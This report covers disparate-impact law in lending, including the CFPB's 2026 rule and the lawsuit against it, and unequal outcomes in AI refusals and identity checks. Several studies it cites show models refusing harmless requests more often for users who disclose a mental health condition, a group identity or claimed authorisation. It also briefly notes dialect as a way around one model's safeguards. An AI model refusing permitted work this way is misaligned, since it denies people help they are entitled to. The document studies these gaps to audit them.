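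The method used by Bartlett and colleagues relies on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that guarantee many American mortgages. These companies take on the risk of default and charge lenders for it on a fixed schedule, so lenders have no credit-risk reason to charge two borrowers in the same category of that schedule different rates. In the 2019 version of the study, Black and Hispanic borrowers nevertheless paid 0.079 percentage points more on loans to buy a home and 0.036 points more on refinancing. On a $300,000 mortgage, that is about $237 or $108 a year, respectively. The estimated total was $765 million a year in the 2019 version and more than $450 million in the published article.

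Disparities on these mortgages were no smaller at online lenders. They were smaller on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that backs mortgages for borrowers with smaller down payments. Removing the loan officer seems to have reduced disparities in part of the market, but an algorithm can also learn to charge more to people who are less likely to compare offers.

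In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Bhutta and Hizmo (2019) dispute that lenders charge minorities more. Borrowers can pay an upfront sum (discount points) in return for a lower interest rate. Using data on rates, points and fees together, Bhutta and Hizmo found that differences in points offset the differences in interest rates. Lenders offered everyone the same trade-off, and minority borrowers more often ended up with a higher rate and a lower upfront cost. I therefore doubt that the rate gap alone measures discrimination, although lenders may have steered some borrowers towards one end of the trade-off.

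### Which causes an explanation or a dispute can fix

Suppose a lender refuses credit cards to three people with low scores. Each gets an accurate list of reasons and can dispute what is in their file.

Someone who has missed payments on two loans has a low score because people with such records default more often, and default is what the lender wants to predict. This person can learn from an explanation of the score what to improve, which may help in a year or two, but there is no false entry to remove. If one group has more people in this position than another, accurate explanations will not change the gap in scores between them. Reducing that gap would take changes outside the scoring system, to incomes, savings or the places where children grow up.

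A recent immigrant who repaid loans for 20 years in another country has a low score because of *biased or missing data*. The Federal Reserve found that recent immigrants repay better than their scores suggest, because their short American files look like those of young people, who tend to be worse risks. Household bills can cause a similar bias, since a debt collector may report an unpaid gas bill while the gas company seldom reports the ones paid on time. A dispute works well against false data, such as a loan that belongs to someone with the same name. The Federal Reserve suggested collecting rent payments or foreign records for immigrants, but a dispute usually can't force a bureau to start doing so.

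The third person has a single credit card, opened two years ago, and has always paid on time. Their score may be too low, too high or about right, and the lender can't tell which. *Lower accuracy for thin files*, unlike biased data, doesn't push everyone's score in the same direction. The lender can truthfully give "too few accounts" as its reason for refusing. The applicant can respond only by borrowing more and waiting, if someone will lend to them. An appeal would help them more than a dispute if the lender had to consider other evidence, such as bank statements or a landlord's letter.

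Disputes could even widen a gap between groups if better-off people file them more often. Finding and reducing such a gap requires examining the scoring model and its results as a whole, which was the purpose of disparate-impact law.

### The disparate-impact test

The legal test for unequal outcomes in credit comes from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high-school diploma or a test score for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they had anything to do with the work. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal even if the company did not intend to discriminate. In 1977, the Federal Reserve, which then wrote the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), stated in Regulation B that Congress had intended the same approach for credit.

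Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) summarises how the test worked for lenders. It has three steps:

1. The person bringing the claim shows that a neutral policy falls disproportionately on a protected group.
2. The lender shows that the policy meets a legitimate business need.
3. The lender still loses if it could reasonably have met that need in a way that affected the group less.

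Refusing everyone below a score of 650 would easily count as disproportionate at the first step, given the gaps in average scores. At the second step, the lender would point out that people with low scores default more often. The Federal Reserve thought a statistically sound scoring model would probably pass this step. Real differences in repayment are therefore usually a good defence. Charging more to people who don't shop around is harder to defend, because it raises profits without reflecting credit risk. Bartlett and colleagues built their study on this reading of the law.

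Most of the interest for scoring models lies in the third step. A developer can build many models from the same data by dropping a factor, changing the weights or adding a new source of information. Some of them will be almost equally accurate overall while refusing different people. Lenders who search for such *less discriminatory alternatives* might end up with choices like these, which are invented:

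| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Approved borrowers who default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60% | 36% | 4.0% |
| Alternative 1 | 59% | 45% | 4.1% |
| Alternative 2 | 58% | 50% | 5.5% |

A lender would struggle to justify keeping the current model over alternative 1, which approves a quarter more Black applicants with almost no increase in defaults. It could reasonably reject alternative 2, which would raise defaults by more than a third. The test doesn't specify how much accuracy a lender must give up, so cases between these two are debatable.

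The Federal Reserve found a real example of such an alternative. In its model, the length of a person's credit history was partly a stand-in for age. Leaving that factor out would have made the model much less accurate, but staff could remove the age effect with less loss of accuracy by taking the weights from an age-neutral model. This raised older people's scores and lowered those of young people and recent immigrants, although the immigrants' scores were already too low for how well they repaid. A change that helps one protected group can therefore harm another, and a lender that checks only the first group won't notice the harm.

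Blattner and Nelson's findings suggest a limit to what such searches can achieve. If thin files are the problem, reworking the same data won't make scores equally accurate, and the best alternative may be to collect more data, such as rent payments.

### The CFPB's rule of April 2026

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule removing the effects test from Regulation B, effective July 21. The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for such a test. A neutral criterion breaks the rules only if a lender designed or applied it as a proxy for a protected trait, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of that trait.

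The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of ECOA, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains that the CFPB takes this phrase to refer to the lender's reasons, because it doesn't mention effects. The earlier interpretation relied on what members of Congress had written about the bill, which the CFPB thinks can't supply words missing from the law. The CFPB also worries that lenders who fear liability for unequal results might start balancing approvals by race, which could conflict with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

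The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*, filed on May 27, 2026, sets out the opponents' arguments. The alliance, a civil rights organisation, points out that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs* when it explained why unintentional barriers were illegal. Congress had that case in mind when it expanded ECOA in 1976, according to a Senate report from the time. Regulators then applied the effects test for almost 50 years. Congress amended the law several times without objecting to the test, and in 1995 and 1997 it failed to pass bills that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination.

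I find the historical argument stronger than the one about wording. In *Griggs*, the phrase came from the Court's own explanation, not from the employment statute, which separately forbids practices that "adversely affect" a worker's status. ECOA has no such clause. The failed bills don't prove much either, since most bills fail, and for many reasons. But the Supreme Court gave weight to similar history in 2015, when it held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The CFPB thought the text was clear enough that it didn't have to consider the law's purpose, but a court may disagree.

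The National Fair Housing Alliance also objects to how the CFPB made the rule. The 32-day public comment period included Thanksgiving, and the agency allegedly dismissed evidence of the costs to borrowers without analysing it. The Alliance also argues that Russell Vought had no lawful authority to run the CFPB. A court could strike down the rule on any of these grounds without deciding what ECOA means.

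The rule also restricts one of the more direct remedies for thin files, the special credit programmes that ECOA lets companies run for groups with particular difficulty getting loans. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes.

### What survives, and the lawsuit

Treating applicants differently because of race or sex is still illegal, as is choosing a neutral criterion in order to do so. The rest depends on the type of loan, the state and the courts:

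- The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over home loans. It doesn't cover credit cards or car loans, or discrimination based on age or marital status.
- New York and Illinois have their own fair lending laws, which courts and agencies there have read as covering disparate impact. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its rule.
- Borrowers can still sue under ECOA and argue that the statute covers disparate impact. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law. They don't have to defer to the Federal Reserve's reading from 1977 either.

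In a state without such a law, someone refused a car loan because of a model's score therefore has to prove intentional discrimination or persuade a court that the CFPB is wrong. Either would be difficult for a person who has seen only their own refusal. Federal supervision has also weakened. According to Cooley, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed its fair lending examinations.

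BLDS and SolasAI, two of the four plaintiffs in *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB*, help lenders test their models for discrimination. They say they have lost work because lenders are cutting back in response to the rule. They have an interest in making this claim, but if it is true, at least some lenders were looking for less discriminatory models because of the law.

The case is before Judge Beryl Howell in the federal district court in Washington. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported that the plaintiffs never asked for a preliminary injunction, which could have kept the old test in place during the lawsuit. The new rule therefore applies to lenders unless the court sets it aside. Both sides agreed to seek a judgment without a trial, based mainly on the CFPB's records of how it made the rule. The court set deadlines of September 29, 2026 for the plaintiffs' motion, November 10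 for the CFPB's opposition and its own motion, December 22 for the plaintiffs' reply, and January 12, 2027 for the CFPB's last brief. Consumer Finance Monitor predicted that the losing side will appeal and that the Supreme Court may well decide that ECOA doesn't cover disparate impact.

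## Unequal outcomes in AI refusals and identity checks

AI companies don't appear to publish the data outsiders would need to compare refusals by race or sex, as the Federal Reserve did with credit scores. Researchers have instead sent models the same request with different descriptions of the user, and measured how often identity checks reject real people from different groups.

The experiments with user descriptions test what a model infers about someone, not how a company's trust metric treats them. Either could be biased when the other is not. For example, OpenAI could run a fair verification process for a model that refuses women more often than men. A model's inferences can still affect the responses a user gets, especially when a chatbot remembers personal details from earlier conversations.

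### Early experiments with user descriptions

In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation began with a short biography that ChatGPT had written, followed by a request the model sometimes refuses, such as a question about how people cheat on tests.

GPT-3.5's refusals differed most clearly by users' politics. It refused 76% of right-leaning requests from liberals and 44% of the same requests from conservatives. For left-leaning requests, it refused 40% from liberals and 68% from conservatives. When users asked for prohibited information, their politics made no significant difference, but the model refused women, younger people and Asian Americans more often. It also refused fans of one American football team, the Los Angeles Chargers, 5% more often than fans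 of another, the Philadelphia Eagles.

The racial differences are less certain than the political ones. Li and colleagues found that two sets of biographies for the same race could get significantly different refusal rates on requests for prohibited information, so some of the gap between races may come from the wording. Every Asian American biography also named the country the family came from, while some Black and white ones did not. The researchers kept only requests that the model refused for some users and not others, so the gaps would be smaller across everyday requests.

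*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested language models on multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the prompt included a biography of a user with little education who wasn't a native English speaker, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused those users 0.03% and 1.83% of the time, slightly less than they refused users without a biography.

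Claude sometimes responded that a question seemed too technical for someone from a small village, although it answered the same question correctly for other users. It also withheld answers about subjects such as nuclear power, anatomy and weapons from less educated Iranian or Russian users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the user biographies they generated were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect.

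### Results on newer models

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested 16 open-weight models and found that sociodemographic descriptions generally affected refusals less as models became more capable. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the later Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1%. Refusals rose among Google's models, from 0.2% for Gemma 7B to 13% for Gemma 2 9B. The researchers concluded that earlier work had overestimated the effect of such descriptions, because the choice of model and task had a large effect. Their evidence on how models treat different users is indirect, because they told the model to adopt an identity rather than telling it who was asking.

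In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) followed up Poole-Dayan's work by asking two open-weight models to complete sentences from Wikipedia. Gemma 3 refused users who described themselves as Black 7.5 percentage points more often than those who described themselves as white. Qwen 3 refused nobody. Almost 98% of Gemma's refusals were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt when the user had already given it. The user then has to ask again, which is a smaller burden than a firm refusal. Gemma gave only 38 firm refusals, and the white user received more of them than any other user.

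Haq and Saldías also found that Gemma rarely refused requests phrased in African American English or Singapore English, and they describe dialect as a way around its safeguards. But leaving out the user's self-description seems to have mattered more than the dialect. Gemma evaded 630 requests from the self-described Black user, 116 in African American English, and 95 in the control condition, which used standard English with no self-description.

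Commercial models can also react to what users disclose. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave models 176 harmless multi-step tasks. Some prompts began with a short bio of an ordinary office worker who likes films and travel. Others added the sentence "I have a mental health condition."

| Model | Refused with no description | With an ordinary description | With the mental health sentence added |
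|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

For Opus 4.5, the ordinary description added about 18 refusals and the mental health sentence added another 14. Across the models and tasks, the mental health sentence had a modest effect that was often not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In a smaller test, sentences about a physical disability or chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect. The results are still worrying for anyone who mentions a diagnosis to a chatbot that remembers past conversations, because the tasks had nothing to do with mental health.

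Other recent tests found almost no gap in refusals. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added one sentence about the writer's identity to more than 1,000 posts about suicidal thoughts or distress and sent them to six models. Refusal rates for marginalised and majority identities differed by at most 2% in all but one case, and no model refused marginalised users more often than majority users. *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) recorded no refusals in 450 responses to mental health questions, whether users said they were straight or LGBTQIA+, or gave no identity.

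Equal refusal rates don't guarantee equal treatment. Goel and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash blamed immigrants' distress on their immigration status in up to 34% of its answers, although their posts didn't make that connection. One model replaced a writer's "financial worries" with "your immigration status".

The bias does not always favour people from rich countries. In *Need or Reputation?* (2026), models chose which of two people should get something such as a paywalled article or an unpublished dataset. Claude picked the person from the Global South about 80% of the time. An audit of one company's model is therefore weak evidence about another's, and even the direction of a gap can change with the task.

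### When saying who you are makes things worse

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that telling models the work was authorised made them more likely to refuse security defenders, such as penetration testers. Such statements may draw attention to the sensitive part of the request, or models may have learned to associate them with attackers, who often pretend to be researchers. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) found a similar effect in four small open-weight models, which refused harmless requests more often when the user claimed official authority. The effect was much weaker in German than in French, so a model could treat two officials with the same job differently because of their language.

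These results support the case for vetting, because a company that has checked a claim can tell the model to accept it. But for people who can't get through the check, an unverified claim may count against them.

### Who fails an identity check

Remote identity checks usually compare a selfie with the photo on a document. The software can wrongly reject the document's owner or wrongly accept somebody else. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms, explains in *FRTE Demographics* that wrongful rejections depend heavily on photo quality. Poor lighting can leave a dark-skinned face underexposed, and a badly placed camera can capture a very tall or short person's face at a poor angle.

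The rate of false matches varies between groups even when the photos are good, for instance because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from one group. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm that wrongly matched 0.1% of pairs of Black women, ten times its rate for white men. A false match could let a thief use a stolen passport to get into an AI company's vetted programme. If the company then required closer matches from everyone, it would stop more thieves but also reject more genuine applicants.

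Tests of algorithms on stored photos miss many of the problems that arise when people use their phones at home. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to US government agencies, therefore recruited people across the country to try complete identity checks on their own phones. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) analysed the results for 3,991 people and five vendors, which they gave animal names. Every rejection counted as an error because all the participants used their own documents.

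| Vendor | Genuine users rejected | Margin, in percentage points | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander users, rejected less |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 | Black users and those with the darkest skin, rejected more |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 | None reported |

Fatima and colleagues call a vendor equitable if no group's rejection rate falls outside the margin. Badger meets this standard, but the margin is so wide that Badger could have rejected 7% of one group and 22% of another and still met it. An auditor can use the standard to judge whether chance could explain a gap, but not whether the gap is small. A check can also treat groups alike by failing most people in all of them, as Hedgehog's does.

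Because the vendors are anonymous, the results can't be applied to Persona, the firm that OpenAI and Anthropic use. The technology has also improved since then. In a presentation with data up to 2026, NIST's Grother described broad gains in accuracy but warned about older algorithms still in use. In an earlier NIST announcement, he pointed out that a second attempt usually fixes a wrongful rejection of this kind. A second attempt helps someone who moved during the selfie more than someone whose phone takes poor pictures in any light. The company also has to allow one, which OpenAI didn't do for Daybreak until after August.

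### People who can't meet the requirements

The GSA study couldn't measure how many people never reach the face check, because everyone who took part had an identity card and a phone with a camera. An applicant to Daybreak also needs a paid plan, a physical security key and an account in a supported region. The rules are the same for everyone, but some people will find them much harder to meet:

- Someone who doesn't drive or travel may have no photo ID, and a transgender applicant may have one with an old name or photo.
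- A blind person may struggle to line up a selfie, and someone with limited use of their hands may find a phone passkey easier to use than a physical key, but OpenAI doesn't accept it.
- A subscription at the same dollar price takes a much larger share of income in a poor country than in a rich one.
- A regional restriction shuts out everyone who lives there, whatever their record.

A person rejected for one of these reasons, like a borrower with little credit history, needs the company to accept other evidence, perhaps a video call instead of a selfie.

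### The order against foreign nationals

The export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 used nationality as a test of trust. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the order, which it received on June 12, covered all foreign nationals, including those it employed.

The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government hadn't ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off Americans too only because it couldn't tell them apart from foreigners in real time. Willison, a software developer, had a script greet Fable 5 about once a minute that evening, and the replies stopped at 9:59pm. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the government lifted the controls.

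Nationality had little to do with the apparent danger. The government gave no details in its letter, but Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. By the company's account, this essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. An American could do that as easily as anyone else. If Anthropic had been able to follow the order exactly, it would have blocked a Canadian engineer who worked on the safeguards while still allowing access to an American criminal.

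A defender of the order could argue that foreign governments can pressure their own citizens, and that nationality is harder to fake than a few weeks of innocent activity. These are reasons for caution about some countries and some uses, but they don't justify treating every foreigner as a risk, including those who have lived in the United States for decades.

The episode also suggests a danger in collecting everyone's passports. Anthropic had to shut out Americans too, so its American customers had their own reasons to want the order lifted. A company that knew each user's nationality could have cut off only foreigners, who have much less influence over the US government. Identity checks would make such an order easier to carry out and perhaps easier to keep in place.

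### A large gap can pass a standard test

American employment regulators use a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule to spot unequal outcomes. They generally treat a hiring test as suspect if one group's pass rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

Suppose 10,000 honest applicants from each of two groups take an identity check, and 96% of group A and 88% of group B pass. Group B's pass rate is about 92% of group A's, well above the 80% the rule requires. But the check rejects 400 honest people in group A and 1,200 in group B, three times as many. Group B's pass rate would have to fall below 76.8% to break the rule, and its members would then fail almost six times as often as group A's.

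The rule works better for a job that few applicants get than for a check that most people pass, because a high pass rate makes even a large difference in failure rates look small. An auditor of identity checks should therefore report both pass and failure rates. The ratio of failure rates can also mislead, since rates of 0.1% and 0.3% differ by a factor of three but by only two people in every 1,000.

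Retries change both the gap and the ratio between two groups' failure rates. If failures are due to chance and everyone who fails tries once more, the final failure rate falls from 4% to 0.16% for group A and from 12% to 1.44% for group B. The gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to about 1.3, but group B now fails nine times as often as group A, up from three times. If the failures come from a document the software can't read, a retry doesn't change either rate.

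Small disparities in separate requirements can also add up. Suppose an applicant must meet four requirements, and 97% of group A and 90% of group B meet each one. Each requirement passes the four-fifths rule on its own. But if the requirements are independent, about 89% of group A and 66% of group B meet all four, so the programme as a whole breaks the rule. An auditor who checks only the identity vendor would miss this.

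### Laws that might apply

Access to an AI model isn't credit, housing or a job, so the American disparate-impact test has no obvious place in a dispute over an AI account. Several other laws might apply:

| Law | What it could cover | Main difficulty for a refused user |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1981, a US civil rights law from 1866 | Refusing someone a contract because of race and, according to some courts, because they aren't a citizen | The user must prove intent |
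| Americans with Disabilities Act | A check that a disabled person can't complete | Courts disagree about businesses that operate only online |
| California's Unruh Civil Rights Act | Discrimination by businesses of all kinds, including on grounds of race, disability, citizenship and primary language | The user must usually prove intent, except where the business has also broken the federal disability law |
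| Federal Trade Commission Act | Unfair practices that harm consumers | Only the government can enforce it |
| EU Racial Equality Directive and Britain's Equality Act | Neutral rules that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage | The company can defend a rule that it needs for a legitimate purpose |

In the United States, a blind applicant probably has the strongest legal claim. Disability law can require a business to make reasonable changes for one person, so the applicant could ask for another way to prove their identity without having to show that blind people fail the check more often. A Black applicant rejected by poor software has a harder case, because the company can truthfully say it used the same software for everybody.

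The FTC has acted against unequal errors before. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and its staff confronted innocent customers. The FTC barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, noting that false matches were more common in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. Losing access to a model is less humiliating than being searched in a shop, but an AI company that kept using a vendor it knew to be inaccurate for one group could face a similar complaint.

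European law is more promising for someone whose only evidence is statistical, because it doesn't require proof of intent. A company could easily show that keeping attackers out is a legitimate purpose. It would have more trouble showing that it needed a particular vendor if another was just as secure and made fewer mistakes. But the EU directive doesn't cover differences in treatment based on nationality, and California's act allows businesses to check immigration status where federal law requires it. So someone shut out by an order like the one in June would mainly have to challenge the government.

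### What an auditor would need

An auditor needs a record of every application, including abandoned ones, and the step at which each ended. A single pass rate doesn't show whether people failed because of a blurred photo, a failed face match or a decision by the AI company. GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* describes plans to break down failures by step and to examine whether people with newer or more expensive phones fail less often.

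When auditing refusals by the model itself, the auditor must count every outcome, including evasions and answers from a weaker model. Many bias tests lose this information because they discard refusals and score only the remaining answers. In one experiment in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about a North Korean person and 20 of 60 about an American. These prompts described someone other than the user, and the model may have been reacting to sanctions on North Korea, but discarding the refusals would have hidden the difference whatever its cause.

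Putting the refusals back didn't solve the problem, because most of the scoring tools that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones treated a polite refusal as unbiased. As a result, the group that Llama refused more often appeared to be treated better. In a second experiment, the filter initially missed 20 refusals because they contained a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Correcting this raised the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.15 to 1.76.

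The auditor also needs to know which group each person belongs to. A passport gives age, nationality and usually sex, but seldom race or disability. A company could ask its users, but many would reasonably hesitate to give such details to a firm that is deciding whether to trust them. Guessing race from names or addresses avoids having to ask, but wrong guesses can hide part of the difference between groups. If the guess is wrong for 20% of people in each of the two equally large groups above, the measured pass rates become 94.4% and 89.6%. Group B then appears to fail less than twice as often as group A, when it actually fails three times as often.

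An outside body can collect the demographic information instead. In its study, GSA kept participants' demographic answers, while the vendors saw only what they needed to check an identity. The vendors had to delete that data within 24 hours, and the university researchers received records without names. An AI company could similarly send an auditor the outcomes labeled with random codes, and volunteers could tell only the auditor their race or disability. The company would get back only totals for each group. Volunteers may differ from other applicants, so the auditor should compare the volunteers' pass rate with everyone else's.

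The test also needs enough volunteers. If 96% of honest applicants in one group pass and 88% in another, 100 applicants from each group are barely enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence, and 50 are too few. A company whose vetted programme has few members from some groups may never collect enough cases, and would learn more by paying people to test the check, as GSA did.

Unequal outcomes by disability are the hardest to measure this way. Fatima and colleagues compared people by age, gender, race and skin tone, but not by disability. Disabilities cause quite different problems, so an average for all disabled applicants could hide the fact that blind people cannot complete a check that deaf people find easy. An auditor can find such problems without statistics by watching a few people with different disabilities try to complete the process.
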